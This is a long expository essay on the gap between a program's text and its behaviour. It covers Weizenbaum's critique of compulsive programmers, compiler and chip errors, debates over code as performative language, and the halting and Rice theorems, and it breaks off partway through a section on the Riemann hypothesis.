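Weizenbaum says that compulsive programmers know they can make the computer do anything they want, yet constantly see evidence that they have failed. He says they are most excited when hunting a stubborn error. The system then seems to have taken on a life of its own, and has "certainly" slipped from the programmer's control. But in Partisan Review he says that this is also when the idea that a computer can be "made to do anything" is "most soundly based in reality".

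His reason is that the programmer created the misbehaving program. So its misbehaviour can come only from something the programmer did, which the programmer can "presumably" come to understand, undo and do better.

This is sound for one error in a program of modest size. It is much less sound for the patched systems that Weizenbaum describes a page earlier, where people can find out how the parts affect each other only by trying things. Programmers can change any line they wrote, but that doesn't mean they know which one to change. Weizenbaum writes that the computer challenges the programmer's "power, not his knowledge", and he is right that the programmer isn't missing any fact about the outside world. But somebody stuck on a bug already has complete power over the text and still doesn't know what to type. They don't know what the text implies, and Turing had already argued that knowing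 this is a kind of knowledge too.

The essay comes closest to distinguishing text from execution in its comparison to a script and its performance. Weizenbaum had made a similar point in a 1972 article, writing that programming languages describe processes and that machines can carry them out. In both, he emphasizes how faithfully the execution follows the text. The neater statement that programmers control what a program says but not what it does is a later reader's paraphrase of the bind he describes. He does use the phrase "what the machine says" in the 1972 article, but he means the machine's output. *The Limits of Computation*, a recent discussion of Weizenbaum's work, also takes that passage to be about how hard it is to contest a computer's decision.

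### Gamblers and debuggers

Weizenbaum thinks the closest parallel to the compulsive programmer is the compulsive gambler. The psychoanalyst Edmund Bergler had written that such gamblers are certain they will win and have unlimited faith in their own cleverness. Weizenbaum describes how they explain away the losses that ought to cure them. A gambler who loses while carrying a rabbit's foot still believes in it. He remembers that a blonde woman stood behind his chair the last time he won, and decides that he needs both. When this fails too, he decides that the combination works only on Thursdays.

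The philosopher Michael Polanyi identified three ways in which closed belief systems withstand contrary evidence. In Partisan Review, Weizenbaum applies all three to gamblers and programmers.

| How the belief survives | Gambler | Compulsive programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Another belief in the system explains each failure | "I lost because I didn't tie my shoelace" | "The program failed because of a merely technical error" |
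| The believer keeps adding exceptions | The trick works only on Thursdays | A special subprogram handles each embarrassing case |
| No rival idea gets a chance to take root | He refuses to take the laws of probability seriously | He doesn't read the literature on the subject his program deals with |

Weizenbaum then admits that the programmer, unlike the gambler, "has some foundation in reality for his certainty," because programmers have created their own world on a universal machine. This difference considerably weakens the comparison.

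A belief about a single bug is easy to refute. A programmer who suspects a particular line can change it, run the program again on the same input and see whether the error is still there. The gambler with a rabbit's foot wins only by coincidence, but the programmer's repairs work because the line really was at fault. Weizenbaum himself reports that after a deep repair, many parts of a program that had produced only gibberish may suddenly produce exactly the intended results. Programmers who have seen this happen hundreds of times have good reason to expect that they will find the next bug too.

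Programmers have weaker grounds for thinking that the whole program will one day work than for thinking that they can fix any particular bug. Suppose a program has 20 faults, and each repair introduces half a new fault on average. The programmer will need about 40 repairs (20, then 10, then 5 and so on). If each repair introduces 1.1 new faults instead, the program will have about 30 faults after 100 repairs. The programmer fixes every bug he works on in both cases, so he can't tell from his record of repairs whether the program is getting better.

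Weizenbaum's claim that every modification makes some part collapse would put compulsive programmers in the second case. He has no measurements to support it, and each repair would presumably do less damage to a better-planned system. But anyone could check by counting the known faults each month, so the belief that the program is nearly finished is unfalsifiable only if the programmer refuses to count.

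Programmers do add exceptions in the way Weizenbaum describes. Someone could keep lowering the threshold in the square-root program indefinitely, succeeding each time, without doing the algebra that would reveal the real fault. That algebra is the kind of theory Weizenbaum accuses compulsive programmers of ignoring. His complaint is strongest here, and it doesn't depend on comparing programmers to gamblers. The programmer treats his successes as evidence about the whole program, when they are evidence only about the inputs he tried.

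Weizenbaum weakens the comparison further by extending it to scientists. He says most of them believe that science will eventually do whatever it has not yet done. He quotes Polanyi's view that the same three devices protect scientific theories. If the devices protect good theories as well as superstitions, finding them in a programmer's thinking doesn't show that the programmer is wrong.

### When institutions depend on the program

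In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science*, Weizenbaum (1972) had already given a non-psychological explanation of how people lose control of large programs. Teams of programmers build huge systems over many years, he wrote, by stringing together whatever techniques make them work. By the time anyone uses the system, most of the original programmers have left or turned to other work, and no person or small team can understand its inner workings. He credited Wiener with foreseeing this. It can happen even if nobody on the team is compulsive, so the compulsive programmers in the later essay seem inessential to the argument.

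Weizenbaum praised Dendral and Mathlab, complicated programs for chemistry and applied mathematics, because both rested on explicit theories. Unless Mathlab has a programming error, a user who thinks its result is wrong is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics and can look it up. The patchworks rest on no theory that a user could look up and dispute. His examples of patchworks were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games at the Pentagon, though he described neither in any detail.

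Weizenbaum drew two conclusions. People make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and the rules become "immune to change", because any substantial modification is likely to stop the whole system from working. The second conclusion goes further than Minsky's essay or Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner could have turned off the machines at any time. Anyone with access to the Pentagon's programs could still edit any character in them. But if nobody can tell which edits would leave the system working, and the Pentagon can't do without it, then people can no longer use their control over the text to correct the system. As evidence, Weizenbaum cited the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but people could neither change much nor get rid of, because too many others had come to depend on them.

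Weizenbaum also thought that responsibility disappears. When his father invoked the highest authority by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine its author and decide whether to agree. But the Pentagon's systems, he wrote, have "in a very real sense no authors". He means that although teams of people wrote them, a reader can't find in the text any person's judgement to argue with. Minsky's remark about the missing programmer makes the same point, but Weizenbaum draws a much less cheerful conclusion from it.

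Minsky wouldn't have called the lack of foresight a loss. He argued that people with a vague idea can get what they want from a program, against the objection that every program does something definite. Such people would usually be delighted with any of a range of results, and they don't have to write down one particular procedure. Where their idea is uncertain, the program's text can contain rules for generating procedures or choosing among them, and the program need never behave the same way twice. Programmers who work like this deliberately give up foresight and get a program that can do things they could not have spelled out.

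The two accounts hardly differ on the facts. Minsky even warned, in brackets, that interactions between patches might make a program worse and leave nobody able to fix it. But Minsky's programmer sits at the console and can recognize an acceptable answer, and no one is harmed if the program fails to solve a puzzle about missionaries. Weizenbaum's officials rely on the program's judgment, so they may not recognize a bad answer, and they depend on the program too much to switch it off. Giving up the ability to predict what a program will do is reasonable for people who can still check and correct the results, but dangerous otherwise.

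### The reviewers' replies

Several scientists who reviewed Weizenbaum's 1976 book accepted that complex programs are hard to understand but disagreed about what to do. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Bruce Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford, called this difficulty a great shortcoming, though one that people had already noticed. He trusted competent managers who understand the basis of a program's decisions and are able and willing to override them. He also wanted programs that could show their line of reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions.

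Buchanan had helped to build Dendral, and his remedy suits programs like it. A patched-together program could also print a list of the steps it took, but if a step is there only because it once made some trouble go away, a manager who sees it still can't tell whether to trust the result. By Buchanan's standard, nobody could competently manage the systems that worried Weizenbaum, because nobody understood the basis of their decisions.

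The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was more willing to do without understanding. In a 1976 review, he argued for letting programs grow more and more complex from a human starting point. According to a note by Lederberg, the New York Times Book Review accepted the piece but apparently never printed it. He found it hard to see how programs that people write out in full detail could solve some of the harder problems. But he held that the cleverness of the designers was no reason to trust a program grown this way. Each one becomes "another experiment, to be validated only by experience" (Lederberg, 1976).

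This is good advice for a program whose failures do little harm, and it puts Lederberg close to Minsky, but it is harder to follow when the program controls a weapon. In 1972 Weizenbaum had described how a programming error the previous September destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once, and warned that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles. The accident shows that experience can reveal an error too late to prevent the damage, though it doesn't show that nobody understood the program.

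Weizenbaum feared that hackers without a deep theory could produce intelligent programs. Benjamin Kuipers, of MIT's AI laboratory, considered this exceedingly unlikely in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). Lederberg's guess now looks more accurate, since present-day trained systems are not programs that people wrote out in detail, and their developers had no deep theory of intelligence. Kuipers also insisted that a human is responsible for any act of a machine, even though computers are more capable of "unanticipated action" than other machines. He did not say which human, and that is hard to decide when the people who wrote the program have left and the people who use it can't read it.

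McCarthy replied that Weizenbaum blamed the wrong thing. If the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, McCarthy wrote, the assumptions are at fault, not rationality. They might be wrong data or, worse, something built into the program. This is true, but it helps only if someone can find the wrong assumption, and the 1972 article had argued that no one can in the largest systems. The two men never really discussed this. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) goes through the five main points McCarthy had found in the book, and none of them concerns programs that nobody understands.

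### Incomprehensible to whom?

In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, Rosenberg (1980) tries to make precise the vague complaint that nobody understands a program. Rosenberg argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on the context in which people use it and the criteria by which they judge it, so incomprehensibility is not a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's reservation system may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

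The definition distinguishes control over a program's text from the ability to predict its behaviour, whereas "nobody understands it" treats these two kinds of control as one. The clerks can predict what the system will do when they book a seat, although they have never seen its text. The analysts can read and change any line of the text, but they can't predict how a change will affect the bookings.

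Rosenberg uses "system" to mean the programs and the people who design, maintain and use them. The incomprehensibility that the thesis mainly addresses therefore often starts when people reshape a problem so that a computer can handle it and leave out whatever doesn't fit. It doesn't come mainly from coding errors or obscure programming. These changes to the problem may leave users unable to see how the system relates to the problem they believe it is solving. Rosenberg calls such a system functionally incomprehensible, and the term could apply even if every line of the program were clear.

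Users of incomprehensible systems tend to rely on the machine's output because the alternative is to do the work themselves. Rosenberg argues that this reliance eventually becomes unjustified trust. The thesis offers little evidence of how common the problem was. It reports that a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs considered incomprehensible systems the industry's most serious problem, but a footnote gives the source as "Hearsay." The thesis's definition of incomprehensibility is more useful than this warning, because it lets someone investigate who has to understand a system and what they need to be able to do with it.

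It also explains why Rosenberg expected only limited help from better programming. Stricter rules for structuring a program's text and proofs that the program is correct can make it easier to understand, but they don't address the decisions people made, before writing any code, about which problem to solve and which parts of it to ignore.

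## Does a running machine do what the program text says?

The writers in this argument mostly assumed that a working computer carries out its program exactly as written. Samuel mentioned malfunctions only in passing, and Weizenbaum thought the physical machine mattered no more than how a chess player grips the pieces. If they were right, a program's text would be enough to explain why it misbehaved. But no processor can directly run the line "Replace R by the average of R and X/R". The line has a physical effect only through several other programs and a good deal of electronics, and the programmer usually made none of them.

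| Stage | What happens to the line | What can make the behaviour differ from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | A compiler turns it into instructions to divide, add, halve and store | The language leaves a case open, or the compiler has an error |
| Linking | A program called a linker joins these instructions to libraries of ready-made code, such as code for printing numbers | The people who wrote the pieces made different assumptions |
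| Arithmetic | The processor calculates with a fixed number of digits | Rounding |
| Electrical signals | Circuits switch between voltages in time with a clock | A defective chip or a stray cosmic ray |
| Effects outside | A number appears or a motor turns | A broken wire, or a block in the wrong place |

Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe a chain of this kind that produces the software for safely shutting down nuclear reactors. Engineers at the French company Framatome drag blocks from a menu of more than 100 types and draw connections between them. A code generator turns the diagram into a C program. A separate tool, which shares no source code with the generator, then checks that the program has every block and connection in the diagram and no others. After this check, a compiler produces instructions for the processor.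 The final outputs are electrical, such as a current of 4 to 20 milliamps or a 24-volt signal. Once the engineers have finished the diagram, nobody may intervene in the later steps.

### Gaps in the language

A compiler can change what a program does without making a mistake. The official standard for C, the language most operating systems are written in, does not fully specify what a program must do in many situations. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which leave a program with no meaning under the standard, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, in which the compiler may choose from several options.

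For example, adding 1 to the largest whole number that a variable can hold is undefined. Several compilers of the time treated "x + 1 is greater than x" as true for every x, yet gave the most negative number as the result of adding 1 to the largest. Programmers also introduced undefined behavior when they tidied up Google's Native Client, software for running untrusted programs safely. Their new code shifted a 32-digit binary number by 32 places, which is undefined, and the compiler turned a safety check that was still visible in the program text into an instruction that did nothing.

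The text of a program that does several things at once may also not determine its result. The computer scientist Marieke Huisman gives an example in a reply to Grimmelmann's *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (2023). A variable x starts at 0. One computation adds 4 to it, and another multiplies it by 4. If the addition happens first, x ends up as 16. If the multiplication happens first, x ends up as 4. (It can also end up as 0, if both computations read x before either has stored a result and the multiplication stores last.) The text allows all of these results because it doesn't guarantee which computation is faster. Huisman adds that one type of hardware might always produce the same result, so a programmer who tests the program there may never see the others.

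### A machine with three digits

Even a simple program with no gaps of this kind depends on the machine's arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the square-root program stops after three passes when X = 2. Suppose instead a machine keeps only three significant digits and rounds every result.

| Pass | R before | X/R | New R | R² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 2.02 | −0.02 |
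| 3 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.02 | −0.02 |

In the second pass, 1.50 and 1.33 add up to 2.83. Half of this is 1.415, which the machine rounds to 1.42. In the third pass, 1.42 and 1.41 also add up to 2.83, so R stays at 1.42. Every later pass repeats the third one, so the program never stops.

A better guess wouldn't help. The machine calculates the square of 1.41 as 1.99 and the square of 1.42 as 2.02, and there is no three-digit number between 1.41 and 1.42, so V can never come within 0.001 of zero. The proof that the program must stop doesn't apply here because it assumes exact arithmetic.

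The compiler can also determine whether a run ends. Monniaux and Boulmé mention in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) that C compilers may merge a multiplication and an addition into one "fused" operation, which can give a slightly different result because the machine rounds once instead of twice. A compiler could do this when calculating V, which is X minus R times R.

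With X = 6, the three-digit machine reaches R = 2.45 on the fourth pass. The exact square of 2.45 is 6.0025. If the machine rounds the square before subtracting, it gets 6.00, so V is zero and the program stops. If it uses the fused operation, V is −0.0025, which is too far from zero for the program to stop. The next average is 2.45 again, so the program runs forever. Both compilers followed the rules in translating the same text, and the fused operation is more accurate than rounding first.

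Ordinary computers keep about 16 significant digits, which is enough for 2 or 6. But near 100 trillion, the numbers they can store are about 0.016 apart, so V can pass the test only if it is exactly zero. For more than half of the inputs of that size, no value of R makes V zero.

### Errors in compilers

Compilers are programs too, so they have bugs. Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program avoids code whose behavior the C standard leaves open, so it has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one version's result differed from the rest, its compiler had probably made an error.

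In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One miscompiled program, only five lines long, sets x to 1 and y to 255, then returns 1 if x is greater than y and 0 if it isn't. The compiler that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux produced code that returned 1. (A row of eight 1s in memory stands for 255 in one type of variable and −1 in another, which may explain the mistake.) Ubuntu's compiler was a heavily patched version of GCC, a standard compiler, and the unpatched version got the answer right, so Minsky's worry about patches evidently applies to compilers too.

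The team also ran a million random programs through 21 releases of GCC and another compiler, LLVM. The rate of wrong results ranged from about 7.5 percent for the worst release to 0.0002 percent for the best. A programmer could therefore write correct program text, compile it without any warning and get the wrong behaviour. The rates don't measure how often the compilers miscompiled ordinary programs, because Csmith is designed to generate unusual combinations of features.

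One compiler, CompCert, did much better. It comes with a computer-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the C program should, provided the program avoids undefined behaviour. Csmith found six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code, but all were in a part the proof did not cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong code from the version then under development.

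Monniaux and Boulmé later examined what CompCert's users still have to trust, and found that every known bug was outside the proved parts. In one variant of CompCert, the proof covered the choice of each instruction but not the routine that wrote out its name, which wrote "and" for "nand", an instruction that gives the opposite answer. Another bug, in code for copying blocks of memory, silently produced wrong results on four types of processor. The proof also assumes that a program's request for memory always succeeds, which no real machine can guarantee.

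Two correctness proofs may also rest on different assumptions. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, an operating system kernel with its own proof of correctness. Heiser would not rely on CompCert to extend that proof to the compiled kernel, because he could not be certain that both proofs made the same assumptions about what C programs mean. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), which describes a tool for checking C programs called CopilotVerifier, says that a different compiler, version or setting could in principle change a program's meaning, and leaves it to users to make sure that this doesn't happen.

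Framatome uses CompCert for its reactor software and avoids the extensions that lack a proof. Berard and Kreckel noticed that the compiled programs copied memory inefficiently. The routine responsible was the unproved one that had caused trouble on four types of processor. They replaced it with a proved version to make the programs faster, which also meant there was one fewer unproved routine to trust.

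### Errors in processors

Even a correctly compiled program can give wrong results if the chip running it is defective. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres are defective despite passing the manufacturers' tests. The industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 per million silently miscalculate, meaning a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result with no sign of an error. The rate of silent miscalculation ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, also report a rate of roughly one chip in a thousand.

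These chips are wrong only occasionally. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. One programmer with one computer can therefore nearly always ignore the problem, and Weizenbaum's comparison to a chess player's grip is fair. But a company with a million chips would get about 20 wrong results a day if its thousand faulty ones all went wrong at the median rate, which is too many to ignore.

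Vavelidou and colleagues also found that a defective processor can carry out the same instruction twice on the same numbers, within one run of a program, and give two different answers. They used this to catch bad chips, by making programs repeat their instructions and compare the results. They tested more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective, and found errors on 100. Only one of the 100 failed when tested with a single instruction. On the rest, the error appeared only after a particular sequence of other instructions.

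This complicates the idea that text, machine and inputs together determine a program's behaviour. The idea may still be true if "the machine" includes every voltage on the chip at every moment, but nobody can record all of that, so nobody can repeat the run exactly. Programmers normally find bugs by running a program again on the same input. Here the second run may show no error, and they may spend a long time looking for a fault in a correct program text. Mitra and colleagues report that experts can take several months to prove that a chip is defective. When Google returned selected chips to their manufacturers, the manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36 percent of cases.

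Even a flawless chip controls only its own output signals. Framatome's compiled program can produce the right 24-volt signal, but whether a pump then stops depends on the wiring and the pump.

### Fetzer's objection to program proofs

In 1988, long before CompCert, the philosopher James Fetzer made a general argument from gaps like these. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in Communications of the ACM, he distinguished between abstract and physical machines. An abstract machine satisfies its axioms by definition, so a proof can establish how a program behaves on it. A physical machine may not satisfy them, and people can find this out only by observing it. Fetzer concluded that no proof about a text can guarantee what will happen when a real computer runs it. He thought program verification seemed plausible only because "program" can mean either the text or the thing that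 runs.

Many computer scientists were furious. Ten of them, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, wrote a joint letter to the journal attacking the article and the editors who published it. They considered it a caricature of their field, because people who prove things about programs know they are reasoning about a model of the machine. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic. They suggested that verification's public image exaggerated what its practitioners privately believed it could do.

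Fetzer was right about the logic, and his critics could concede it without giving up much. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, lists what people must still trust after a proof: the model of the processor, parts that have no model (such as the linker or the operating system), and the tools that check the proof. The processor model can be wrong for a particular chip, since one chip in a thousand does not fit its model.

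A proof about a model can still be good evidence about real machines. CompCert's proof was also about a model, yet Csmith found no errors in the proved parts, though it found errors in the equivalent parts of every other compiler it tested. The proof also narrowed the search for bugs from the whole compiler to the unproved parts, where people then found them. Framatome does not treat the proof as a guarantee, and Berard and Kreckel describe a broad consensus that developers of nuclear software must also test the final product thoroughly.

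### Is code a language that acts?

Media theorists have also debated the gap between text and execution. Philosophers call an utterance performative if saying it does something, as when an official pronounces two people married. The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles argued in 2005 that code is performative in a much stronger sense. She wrote that a wedding works by changing what people think, whereas running code changes how a machine behaves. The media theorist Alexander Galloway had called code "the only language that is executable" in 2004. He also held that source code is "logically equivalent" to the compiled version, like the same number written in two notations.

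Their colleague Wendy Hui Kyong Chun once held a similar view. In *Controlling Code* (2006), she wrote that code "almost always does what it says" because it needs no human acknowledgment. Two years later, in *On "Sourcery," or Code as Fetish* (2008), she quoted Hayles and Galloway to disagree with them, and wrote that code does not "always nor automatically" do what it says. Both statements can be true, but her emphasis had moved from how rarely code fails to how much has to happen before it works.

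Part of Chun's case is technical. Compiling source code involves more than changing its notation. In her example, adding 1 and 2 takes five lines in a language close to the machine's own: load one number, load the other, add them, store the result and finish. In the hardware, a circuit briefly gives a false value whenever its input changes, and neighbouring signals can interfere with each other, so engineers have to control timing carefully.

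All of this is correct, and it refutes Galloway's comparison. Rewriting a number in another notation can't turn 0 into 1, but Ubuntu's compiler did. His idea of equivalence still reasonably describes what a compiler should achieve, and CompCert's proof shows that people can establish something close to it. Chun's claim that it rests on "a leap of faith" is too strong for the parts that somebody has proved. Her point about circuits makes less difference to behaviour, because engineers time the signals so that the false values have no effect, and on a sound chip they succeed.

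Chun's best-known claim is that source code becomes a source only "after the fact", once it has been combined with a compiler, libraries and circuits. If this means that a text has no effect by itself, it is true, but programmers could still control what the machine does, just as people control lamps with switches that do nothing without a power station. In Electronic Book Review's *Critical Code Studies Conference* (2011), which records a discussion of Chun's work, Jeff Nyhoff suggests a more practical reading, in which programmers write much of their source code through repeated runs, so the final text partly records what earlier versions did. This reading fits Weizenbaum's patchers well.

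Chun also calls source code a fetish, meaning that people credit the text with a power that really lies in relations among people and machines. She thinks this flatters programmers, who seem to turn words directly into deeds, and hides the work of execution. These claims are about people, so no test of compilers could settle whether she is right. But her example of Dijkstra is a poor one. She treats his advice on keeping program and process in step as reducing execution to the written command, when he gave it because he thought the process was what really mattered.

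McKenzie Wark, another media theorist, replied to Chun in Public Seminar that other fetishes are supposed to offer imaginary control, but "code really does control things". Refusing to accept this, Wark wrote, might be the real fetishism. Wark also asked why Chun stops at the machine, since it needs energy and somebody had to manufacture it from materials that are often rare. A car mechanic can replace a gasket without knowing the metallurgy of the engine block.

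Wark is right that code controls things. For example, loosening the threshold in the square-root program makes the run for X = 2 end sooner. The compiler and the chip make this possible, but they stay the same, so the change in the text explains the change in behaviour. The same reasoning settles how far back to look for an explanation. If two people run the same text on the same input and get different results, the text can't explain the difference, so they have to look at the compiler or the chip, though rarely as far back as the mine.

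### Grimmelmann's three meanings

Whether code "does what it says" also depends on what we take it to say. Evan Buswell brought an example from 1987 to the discussion of Chun's work. A short program compared −1 with 2 in two slightly different ways, and both times it printed that −1 was greater. In the first comparison, the 2 was in a variable that can't hold negative numbers, so the compiler followed a rule of the language and converted the −1 to match, which turned it into a huge positive number. In the second, the programmer had asked for an ordinary 2, and the compiler made a mistake. Nobody could tell from the output which result was correct.

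The law professor James Grimmelmann separates the standards that people might apply in a case like this. Here they are for the version of the square-root program whose last line prints V instead of R, run with X = 2 on a defective chip.

| Kind of meaning | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive functional meaning | What this computer did on this occasion | Whatever the chip printed |
| Literal functional meaning | What a correctly working computer would do under the language's rules | −0.000006 |
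| Ordinary functional meaning | What reasonable programmers would expect if the program had no bugs | About 1.414 |

A program always does what it says in the naive sense, because its naive meaning is whatever happens when it runs. The compilers and circuits Chun discusses can make the naive meaning differ from the literal one, and the bugs that troubled Minsky and Weizenbaum make the literal meaning differ from the ordinary one. Grimmelmann points out that debugging would make no sense without both literal and ordinary meanings, since a programmer changes the text to bring its literal meaning closer to the intended one.

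He argues that the literal and ordinary meanings are "inescapably social". In Python, 2 ** 3 gives 8 because Python's users have agreed that ** means "to the power of". Anyone can modify their own copy of Python so that ** means multiplication, and 2 ** 3 then gives 6. Huisman objects that computer scientists have a well-defined notion of a program's meaning, its formal semantics, which describes the program's behaviour as a mathematical object. When the formal semantics disagrees with another description, it normally takes precedence.

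These views are closer than they sound, because people have to choose a formal semantics, and Grimmelmann accepts that once they have agreed on the rules, what a particular program means under them is not a matter of opinion. The three-digit machine shows why the choice matters. If the language's rules require exact arithmetic, the machine is malfunctioning when the square-root program runs forever, but if they require three-digit arithmetic, the machine is working correctly and the programmer chose a threshold that is impossible to meet. Where C leaves a program's behaviour undefined, the program has no literal meaning, so the machine cannot depart from it.

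Courts have to choose among these meanings. If a faulty cash machine gives $1,000 to anyone who holds down the right six buttons, the naive meaning would entitle people to keep the money. In 1991 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had exploited holes in existing programs, including the mail program sendmail, to spread a self-copying program across thousands of computers. The court relied on what sendmail was for, although sendmail's text allowed what Morris did. Grimmelmann thinks the literal meaning is fairer in other cases. A website's owner can use the word "Disallow" to list pages that search engines should leave out. If the owner types "Dsallow", anyone can see what the owner meant, but search engines are free to index the pages.

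## How much can be known in advance from the text?

If the compiler has no errors, the chip never fails and the memory never runs out, the text and the inputs determine everything the machine will do, so a reader has all the evidence needed to predict it. Running the program shows what it does on only one input, and only until the reader stops watching. A program that is still running after an hour may finish a second later or never. For Minsky's square-root program, a few lines of algebra were enough to show whether it finishes for each positive input. Programmers would like a method that does the same for any program.

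### The halting theorem

No such method exists, and the proof is short. Imagine that someone has written a program called Checker. It takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always finishes by printing either "stops" or "runs forever". Suppose it is always right. A programmer could then do the following:

1. Write a new program, Contrary, that contains Checker as a part and takes the text of a program as its input.
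2. Have Contrary use Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. (This is a perfectly ordinary input. A program that counts words can count the words in its own text.)
3. If Checker prints "stops", have Contrary loop forever. If Checker prints "runs forever", have Contrary stop.
4. Run Contrary on the text of Contrary.

If Checker prints "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops, so Checker is wrong either way. Everything else in Contrary is easy to write, so Checker must be the part that can't exist. The argument makes no assumption about how Checker works, so a cleverer design or a faster computer would not help.

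*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes several writers who credit Turing's 1936 paper with this proof, and examines whether they are right. In that paper, Turing was interested in machines that print the digits of a number forever, so a machine that stopped had failed. The questions he proved undecidable were closely related to the halting problem.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of possible states, and if it returns to an earlier one without new input, it will repeat the same steps forever. In principle, someone could find out whether a program stops by running it until it finishes or returns to an earlier state. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody can rely on this method.

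### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to nearly everything else people want to know about what programs compute. His theorem covers properties that two programs must either share or both lack if they give the same outputs for the same inputs and fail to stop for the same inputs. Such a property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice proved that for every non-trivial property of this kind, no program can correctly determine from the text of every possible program whether that program has it.

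No program can always detect whether another program gives the square root of every positive number to within one percent. Suppose a program called Judge could. To find out whether a program P stops on an input I, someone could write a new program that takes a number X, runs P on I, ignores the result, and then calculates the root of X properly. The new program calculates roots accurately if P stops on I, and never reaches that calculation if P doesn't. Judge's output for the new program would therefore show whether P stops on I, and the halting theorem rules out a program that can always determine this. The same construction, with small changes, works for any other non-trivial property.

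The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text itself, such as whether a program has more than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting. It also doesn't cover what a program does within a limited number of steps. Running a program on the input 2 for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

### What people can still find out

Both theorems rule out a single method that is right about every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, as with the algebra for Minsky's, or use a method that sometimes gives no verdict. Many compilers use such a method. They translate a program only if they can establish that it will never, for example, add a number to a word. As a result, they reject some programs that would have run without trouble, and programmers rewrite them.

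Programmers can also avoid the hard cases by choosing what to write. If the machine sets a maximum number of passes for every loop before entering it, the program has to stop. With a limit of 100 passes, Minsky's program would stop even for −2, though somebody would have to decide what it should print.

Research on very small programs shows how far case-by-case reasoning can go. A Turing machine is the idealized computer that Turing described in a 1936 paper. It has an endless tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. These rules are the machine's program text, and a five-state machine has only ten.

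If a four-state Turing machine starts on a tape of zeros and eventually stops, it does so within 107 steps. With five states the limit is 47,176,870, so someone who watched the longest-running one that stops for 47 million steps and concluded that it ran forever would have been wrong. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proved the five-state limit by showing that each of the roughly 63 trillion possible five-state machines either stops within it or never stops.

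People begin to get stuck at six states. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, count 1,094 unsettled six-state machines as of August 2026. Researchers understand one of them, Antihydra, almost completely. After its first 11 steps, its behaviour amounts to repeatedly updating a number *n* and a counter. If *n* is even, the counter goes up by 2 and *n* becomes 3*n*/2 + 2. If *n* is odd, the counter goes down by 1 and *n* becomes (3*n* + 3)/2. The machine stops if *n* is odd when the counter is at zero.

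| Round | Number | Counter | Effect on the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | up 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | up 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 | up 2 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | down 1 |
| 5 | 36 | 5 | up 2 |
| 6 | 56 | 7 | up 2 |

If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, the counter rises by about one every two rounds, and a return to zero becomes less and less likely. bbchallenge's *Cryptids*, a list of machines like this, describes Antihydra as "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". Nobody has proved that it never halts, even though the rules let people skip over huge numbers of steps at a time. Dos Santos and colleagues built an AI system that found exact rules of this kind for eleven more six-state machines, and whether any of those machines halts is also unknown.

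### The Riemann machine

Researchers found Antihydra in a search through small machines. Programmers can also deliberately write a program whose stopping depends on an unsolved problem. The program tests a conjecture for 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first counterexample, so it runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) states it roughly as follows in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. The hypothesis is that the actual count of primes up to *n* differs from the count expected under this assumption by not much more than the square root of *n*.

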